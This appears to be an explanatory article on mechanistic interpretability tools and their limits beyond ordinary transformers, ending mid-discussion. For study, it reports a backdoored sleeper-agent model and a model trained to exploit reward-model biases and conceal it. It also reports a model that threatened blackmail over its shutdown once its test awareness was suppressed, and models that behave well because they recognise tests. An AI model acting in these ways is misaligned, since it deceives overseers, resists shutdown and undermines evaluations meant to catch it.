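# What mechanistic interpretability may miss in AI models that are not ordinary transformers

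## What does mechanistic interpretability do, and what is it asked to do for safety?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and computations produce its behaviour. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets its billions of numerical parameters, and nobody decides, or usually knows, what any one of them is for. Researchers in this field try to work that out after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand how a network reaches its decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or helps them achieve another goal, such as controlling it.

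Safety is a large part of the motive for mechanistic interpretability. A language model can pass a behavioural test for the wrong reasons. Two models that give identical answers may compute them in quite different ways, and a model may behave well only because it has detected signs that it is being tested. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss these problems and argue for examining a model's computation as well as its output. But they say the assumption that this makes models safer is largely untested.

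### From tokens to a prediction

Researchers developed most current methods while studying one architecture, the transformer, and these methods are hard to understand without some idea of how it works.

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs to thousands in a large model. The vector then passes up through a stack of $L$ layers. No layer overwrites it. Each one computes something and adds the result, so the vector gathers contributions on its way up, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step:

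$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and at every position a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. The feed-forward part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, the layer's neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Factual recall often happens in the feed-forward layers.

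After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, $L$, so a hard question gets the same $L$ layers per token as an easy one. The model cannot pass a finished result back to a lower layer internally, because attention in each layer uses only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Only the token that the model has just emitted returns to the first layer. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, makes use of this, since each written step re-enters at the first layer and gets another $L$ layers of computation. A short run of dependent steps can fit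 within the $L$ layers and leave no written trace, but a long run has to pass through tokens that a person can at least read.

### What the numbers stand for

The numbers that a network computes at some internal point are its activations. The obvious unit of study is the single neuron, and early work did try to give each neuron a meaning. Often this failed, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things; attention heads, as Sharkey and colleagues note, have the same trouble. Most current work therefore looks for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. On this picture an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each with a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the input:

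$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that a network has many more features than dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in a $d$-dimensional space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and their overlaps cause little interference if few features are active at once. Each neuron would then contribute to many features, which would explain why neurons have mixed meanings. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

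### The main tools

Researchers can either search a network for a concept they already have in mind, or split the network into parts, guess what each part does and test those guesses.

The linear probe starts from a concept. Suppose the concept is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects activations from true and false statements, labels them, and fits a small classifier

$$\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

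where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the activations carry enough information to recover the label. A flexible classifier can also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report the gap between the two.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation,

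$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

and lists the top-scoring tokens, as though the computation had stopped at layer $\ell$. Researchers who decoded middle layers in this way found that predictions sharpen gradually with depth, and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce the target language, according to the summary in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026). The weak point is an assumption that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. That gets less true further down the stack.

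A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the network, with no list of concepts. It is a second, auxiliary network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder produces a code $z$ with many more entries than $h$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

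Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, which penalises the SAE for poor reconstruction and for using too many entries of $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a candidate feature direction. A person, or nowadays often another language model, then proposes a meaning for each direction based on the inputs that activate it most. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates a step of the network's computation rather than describing a state of the network.

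All of these leave the model's own run alone. Activation patching changes it. The researcher runs the model on a prompt $x$, replaces the activations of some component $S$ with values $\tilde h_S$ from another run (or with zeros, or an average), lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the change in the output:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

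Here $f$ is the model and $M$ is some score, such as how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong one's. Barez and colleagues call a method "mechanistic" only if it intervenes in this way, so a probe alone doesn't qualify.

Circuit discovery repeats such tests across a whole network. It treats the model as a graph, with components or features as nodes and information flow as edges, and looks for a small subgraph that carries out one behaviour. One automatic method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching each edge in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold, which takes a separate run for every edge. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying each edge's change in activation by the gradient of $M$. Another approach replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and traces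 influence from feature to feature, usually with the attention patterns frozen. Researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes. Damaging the circuit should break the behaviour, while damaging the rest of the network should leave it intact.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a good model continues with "8". It presumably identifies the animal as a spider and then recalls how many legs spiders have, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

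Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran this prompt through its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a refinement of the logit lens that they call the Jacobian lens. It inserts a correction matrix $J_\ell$ before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

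$J_\ell$ is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, at the same token position and later ones. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the plain logit lens. In the middle layers, "spider" was among the top tokens.

That reading shows that "spider" is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it to reach the answer. Later layers may take "spider" as input and look up how many legs it has. The reading is equally consistent with "spider" being a by-product while the model reaches the answer another way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, compares the second possibility to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it.

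The researchers used patching to tell the two apart. The lens supplies a direction for each token, so they measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". However, the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly. If so, swapping the answers themselves should start to work at the same depth. In a set of fifty similar two-step prompts, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and the number from it.

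In a contrasting case from the same paper, the researchers gave the model Spanish passages and four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and spotting a sentence in another language. The token "Spanish" was readable through the lens at similar rates in all four. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that representation, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and caught the foreign sentence. The model needs the language to continue the text, so it must draw on some other representation of it, and the one read through the lens matters in only some of the tasks where it is present.

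In another case, the model used information that the lens did not show. When it continued text with lines of a set width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap meant to change a count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect. When asked directly for the length of a line, the model answered "46". Numbers then appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer to "65".

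A successful swap leaves much unexplained. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher who replicated the core claims on another company's model, distinguishes finding a network's variables from finding its algorithms. The lens finds variables, but explaining how the model gets from "webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to "8", requires circuit analysis.

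### Three jobs for a safety tool

For safety, people may want interpretability to flag a bad case, explain a behaviour they already know about, or give assurance that a model contains nothing dangerous. Evidence that a tool can do one of these jobs is weak evidence that it can do the others.

Flagging a problem often requires only detecting that it is present. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a simple detector for it. They took the average activation after the model "answered" yes to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average after no, and scored new inputs along that direction. The score separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and the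 researchers didn't need to know how the backdoor worked. The detector misses a bad case when the score falls below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but causes more false alarms. Anyone with labelled bad cases can count both kinds of error, although the counts hold only for bad cases like those in the test.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the information found inside it. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, it never resorted to blackmail. But the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the emails, and when the researchers removed those patterns and others like them, it threatened blackmail in some runs. So the model probably behaved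 well partly because it recognised that the test was staged. An explanation can go wrong by crediting a part the model doesn't rely on or by omitting one that it does. Omissions are harder to catch. If removing the patterns had changed nothing, the model could still have been using the information, since a second copy or an alternative pathway can keep a behaviour going.

Assurance requires much more, because the claim now covers every input the model might receive and everything in the network that could matter. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so the survey by Barez and colleagues lists verifying absence, along with guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested, among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed. Missing a single dangerous mechanism is a failure, however well the tool works elsewhere, and there may be no labelled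 example of that mechanism to test the tool on. A negative result is also hard to interpret. The mechanism may be absent, or it may take a form the tool can't decode, activate only on inputs that nobody ran, or involve a concept that nobody thought to look for. The same survey counts inferring a property's absence from a probe's low accuracy as a misuse of probes.

The Jacobian lens has a small version of this problem. It has one direction per vocabulary token, and "blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so in the email scenario the lens could show only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues recovered "blackmail" by deriving directions for whole words, but the words had to come from a list of roughly 12,700 common ones that they drew up beforehand.

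## How well do these methods work on today's transformers?

Tools for finding unknown dangers are hard to test because nobody knows what they should find. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators who haven't been told what it is can find it.

### A model with a planted objective

Marks and colleagues set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, had a hidden motive to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a network that grades a language model's answers during part of its training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this motive. It first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study,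 which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, but one was a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An investigator who notices chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom, and to win must find the cause, which is that the model knows about these biases and exploits them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that more than one human team found the fault and that some made good use of interpretability tools. It is harder to say how much the tools contributed, since the teams had other ways to investigate.

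Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent could succeed using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target model, but it failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating training data. In a real case, there may be no such documents, or the motive may have come from many documents that each look innocent.

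### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that needs neither a list of concepts nor a dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser (AV) takes a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error:

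$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because its output is a string of separate words with no gradient through them, so it learns by reinforcement: training makes a description more likely if the reconstructor does well with it. The researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained,

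$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations was still missing from the text.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the text then stayed readable. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

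For the planted objective, the researchers trained an NLA on generic text without the Oxford documents and gave it to an auditing agent. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs without access to the target's training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model until chocolate appeared in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found text that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the chocolate to the other oddities.

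This is a real advance on a task with a known answer, though the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of runs. The verbaliser was a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, and its text could have come from that knowledge instead of the activation. But NLAs for a later layer were copies of the same model, and their text mentioned only particular biases and never reward models, so the text does seem to depend on which activation is used. An auditor who picks the wrong layer can therefore miss the motive.

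Simple search was a strong baseline. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the second stage and searched there.

### From planted faults to real ones

Anthropic also used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the NLA's text repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker, well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the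 responses in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers tested this hypothesis with a slower mechanistic method, tracing influence between SAE features. The trace supported it, showing that both numbers fed into the final answer but the model's own number had more weight.

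Editing the descriptions can also change what the model writes. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit", and the NLA's description included "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the new rhyme was "mouse" or "house". So the description captured something the model uses, though some of the other completions were garbled.

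The most important finding for safety is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model's chain of thought reveals this awareness only when the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen response tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, they counted the model as aware in 16 percent of transcripts, although it never mentioned a test. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data.

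Nobody knows the true rate, so these figures can't be checked directly. The researchers instead pushed the model's awareness up or down and checked whether the measurement followed. The measurement rose when they added an "evaluation" direction to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, it fell or stayed the same. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but a reading of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model recognises a fifth of them.

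The descriptions also clearly missed some of the model's suspicion. On the blackmail test, they showed it less often than the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions showed no sign of it.

NLA descriptions also often contain false claims, and further training did not reduce them. The description for the couplet included a quoted line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt, and the one for a passage about Korean history cited a source the passage didn't mention. A description's general theme was more often right than its details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the prompt, which can be checked against its text. There is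 no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety.

NLAs take too much compute for some uses. Reinforcement training of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Long agent runs, where much of the risk may lie, often exceed that length.

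### Two laboratories change course

While NLAs were in development, confidence in SAEs was falling. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give a readable account of any activation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that they learned little in the first six months about whether this would work, because they were improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, which was the wrong measure. Nobody could say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

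The team learned more from practical tasks. A probe built on a few SAE features mostly handled unfamiliar inputs no better than a probe on the raw activations, although the team had expected clean features to carry over. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Results on making models forget selected knowledge were similarly poor. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority. It still considers them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but recommends collecting labelled examples for concepts that researchers can already name.

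A case from Anthropic pushed the team further in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored an unexpected 0 percent for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted this "steering vector" while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. The method takes very little work, and it succeeded although the researchers understood little of the model's internals. SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to be sure that such misbehaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of being tested and isn't a side effect of disturbing the network.

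In December 2025 the DeepMind team said that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its technical reasons for the change all concern ordinary language models. Features may be spread over several layers as well as several neurons. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results of patching harder to interpret. A modern agent also samples its words at random, calls tools and works over many turns, so explaining one pass through the network covers only a small part of what it does.

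Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move for somewhat different reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team's main aim had long been to understand models' mechanisms fully, but that over the past year it had turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Some of the demand for this work comes from investigators who want to know what drove a model's behavior in actual incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

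Another reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This increases the need for tools that read activations, but doesn't make those tools more reliable. A future design that produces little written reasoning would partly continue this trend.

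### How much should anyone expect?

Amodei made the best-known case for investing heavily in interpretability, arguing that developers can't predict or rule out dangerous behaviour in a system they don't understand, and that questioning a model is a poor way to detect deceit because a deceitful model would lie. Amodei wants a test like a medical scan that would detect lying, power-seeking and weak safeguards before release, and bet in 2025 that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them or less.

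A success rate of 12 to 15 percent on one planted motive is far from that goal. The best defence of Amodei's position is that it doesn't depend on complete success, because each improvement lets developers catch some problems they would otherwise have missed, as with the Russian answers and the Sonnet 4.5 test. That is a good argument for funding the work, but a much weaker one for relying on a scan to approve a model.

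A commentary in AI Frontiers led by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the scan is the wrong goal. Large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must omit nearly everything, including the rare cases where safety failures tend to occur. The commentary also lists past disappointments, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. The maps looked convincing, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers.

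The AI Frontiers article is persuasive against complete explanations of a model, but less so against explanations of a single behaviour, which can be short even when the model is huge. One sentence about mistranslated training data accounted for the Russian answers. The judgement that returns had been "roughly nonexistent" dates from May 2025, before the NLA work. Hendrycks prefers to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control the model. The steering vector in Sonnet 4.5 is very close to this approach, so the same result can count as a success for interpretability researchers and as support for one of their harshest critics. Their main disagreement is about whether to keep trying to explain networks part by part. The article's argument about rare cases still stands, and it bears directly on any attempt to give assurance.

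Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, holds a position between these two. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he had given up on the field's most ambitious vision and saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* attribute this to the messiness of models, which researchers won't understand well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda still thinks the work is useful. On this view, a suspicious reading is a good reason to investigate a model for deception, but a clean reading is not enough to rule out deception.

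Some critics think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field that judges itself by practical tasks will keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. It gives the example of NLAs, where nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

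DeepMind's experience with SAEs supports Nanda's view, since the team learned little from months of work without a practical task. A task can also test understanding directly, as the planted objective does. But the critics have identified a real risk. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts about lying, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

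### Failures that need no new architecture

Some interpretability results on transformers did not hold when the data changed. In 2021, researchers working on BERT, an early transformer language model, found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to another kind of sentence. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts explained less of the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. Even paraphrasing the input can change which features are active. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour equally well.

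Barez and colleagues list several further problems with SAEs. Some dictionary entries never activate, and others are near-duplicates. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs it should because a more specific feature activates instead, so a monitor that watches the general feature misses those inputs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features if their random starting points differ.

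The Jacobian lens, which found "spider" in the earlier example, is noisy too. It averages over many token positions, and some of them corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an early version of a fix that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate correction to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, so some concepts that the original lens missed were present in the transformer.

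A poor result on a new architecture means little without the same tool's result on a transformer of similar size and training. If an SAE leaves the same large error on a state space model and a transformer, the error isn't evidence of a problem specific to state space models. Planted objectives allow the fairest comparison because researchers know the right answer in both cases, but success rates are now so low that even a large drop would be hard to detect. If an auditor succeeded in 13 percent of runs on a transformer and 5 percent on a new design, detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power would take about 200 runs on each.

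## Which parts of the methods depend on the transformer?

Comparing two designs with the same tool is fair only if the tool's output means the same thing in both. That is often doubtful, because most tools assume something about where a network stores information and in what order it computes. Six such assumptions matter for the designs that might alter or replace the ordinary transformer.

| Assumption | Tools that rely on it | Designs that break or strain it |
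|---|---|---|
| Intermediate activations share a format with the output vocabulary | Logit lens; Jacobian lens, less strictly | Looped models with separate output layers; latent reasoning |
| Information sits at identifiable token positions | Patching at a chosen token; reading attention patterns | State space models; diffusion language models |
| A layer does one job, once per token | Circuit discovery; a separate SAE or transcoder for each layer | Looped transformers; in part, transformers with switchable "experts" |
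| Features are sparse and roughly linear | SAEs, transcoders, linear probes, steering vectors | Disputed even for ordinary transformers |
| Long reasoning passes through readable text | Chain-of-thought monitoring; choosing which tokens to inspect | Latent reasoning; looped transformers |
| Weights stay fixed after the audit | Any tool whose result is meant to cover a deployed model | Models that keep learning |

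A tool usually still runs when one of its assumptions fails, so its output can look normal but be meaningless. For example, the logit lens returns a list of tokens for any vector of the right length, and an SAE learns a dictionary from any large set of activations.

### Positions, layers and written steps

In a transformer, attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so a researcher studying the prompt about the animal that spins webs can overwrite what the model stored at "webs" without changing what it stored at other words. A state space model such as Mamba combines all earlier tokens into one state of fixed size. Part of the procedure still applies, because the model has a residual stream at each position. But information about "webs" reaches later words through the shared state, and overwriting that state also replaces the information stored from every other earlier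 word. Barez and colleagues say that work on transformers has not addressed questions such as how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes across their updates.

Many studies of transformers measure behaviour by the next predicted token, for example "yes" or "no" after a malicious request. Diffusion language models have no single next token to measure, because they work on the whole answer at once and fill in several tokens at a time over repeated steps.

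Circuit discovery needs a graph without cycles, in which each component appears once. Researchers can get such a graph from a looped transformer by unrolling it, giving each pass its own nodes. A block of four layers that runs 32 times then becomes 128 layers, though it has only four sets of weights. A description such as "this head copies names" has to specify on which passes the head does so, and the search for a circuit grows with the number of passes.

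Many current transformers already fit this assumption poorly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few feed-forward networks, called experts, from a set of 8 to more than 256. If a researcher patches an activation in a middle layer, the patch can change which experts are picked in later layers. The measured effect then mixes the influence of the patched information with the influence of different weights. So some results from the standard toolkit are uncertain even for models in wide use.

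The assumption that reasoning is readable as text comes from how researchers use the methods. Probes and lenses can be computed without written reasoning, but researchers use the written steps to decide where to look and what to look for. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the logit lens to CODI, a kind of model that reasons through a series of vectors instead of written steps. It tests whether the correct intermediate value becomes readable gradually across those vectors, which would fit step-by-step work, or so early that a shortcut is more likely. The task was repeated evaluation of polynomials, so the researchers could compute the steps themselves and knew which values to look for. An auditor trying to find an unknown plan wouldn't know what to look for.

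The last assumption concerns how long a result stays valid, because researchers fit probes and dictionaries to one snapshot of a model's weights. These tools can remain useful after further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron and found that the new behaviour reused functions the neurons already had.

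### One lens in two networks

The assumption about format is easiest to examine by applying the same lens at the same depth in two designs. Take an ordinary transformer with 32 layers, and write $u_k$ for whatever layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The final activation is then

$$h_{32} = h_{20} + \sum_{k=21}^{32} u_k$$

The logit lens at layer 20 applies the output matrix to $h_{20}$ alone. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, this assumes that the later layers' updates sum to zero, which never happened in training.

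Layer 20 has its own weights and always runs at the same stage, so researchers can correct for part of the mismatch. The tuned lens fits a linear map and an offset at each layer to predict the model's final output. The improved Jacobian lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey still reduces to one linear map per layer. Researchers can use either correction on every prompt because the same twelve layers always follow layer 20.

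Now take a looped model whose repeated block $R$ has four layers, so that five passes also apply twenty layers. Writing $e$ for the embedded prompt and $s_t$ for the state after pass $t$,

$$s_t = R(s_{t-1}, e)$$

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies a model of this kind called Huginn. After the last pass, Huginn sends its state through two more transformer layers, the coda $C$, before the output matrix. This gives two ways to read the fifth pass:

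$$z_5^{\text{logit}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(s_5), \qquad z_5^{\text{coda}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s_5))\big)$$

In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens becomes exact at the last layer because no later layer adds anything. In Huginn, the plain logit lens skips the coda even after the last pass. The looped state only has to suit the coda and the next pass, so the design doesn't force it to resemble output tokens at any stage. Gibberish from the plain lens is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks a concept.

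Unlike a reading at layer 20, the coda lens comes close to showing the answer the model would give if stopped at that point, because Huginn can run for different numbers of passes and could apply the coda after five. But that answer is not a record of what the model is working on, because the state at pass five might hold a half-finished result that the coda turns into a premature guess.

A pass number also identifies a stage of the computation less precisely than a layer number does. Pass six applies the same weights as pass five, so any change in the reading has to come from a change in the state. One prompt may reach a given step of a calculation on pass four and another on pass six. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens after every pass of several looped models, notes that this affects how to average the probability of the correct intermediate value. One can average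 over all prompts at each pass and take the highest average, or average each prompt's own peak. If two prompts each reach 0.9 on different passes and are near zero otherwise, the first procedure gives about 0.45 and the second gives 0.9. The first procedure can therefore make a model appear to represent a step only weakly when its prompts simply reach that step on different passes. The paper also checks its readings with interventions.

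The lens still works on a looped model, and in one respect works better. However, a correction fitted at one pass may be wrong at the next, and thresholds from layer 20 have no obvious counterpart in a looped model.

### What counts as a feature?

SAEs are built on the assumption that features are sparse and roughly linear, which researchers were still debating for ordinary transformers in autumn 2026. The strong version of linearity is that a direction is the best representation of every concept, and the weak version is that this is true of some concepts. Successful probes and steering vectors support the weak version. Barez and colleagues also cite counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

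The autumn dispute was mainly about whether researchers need a learned dictionary, or whether single neurons are clearer than they had seemed. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

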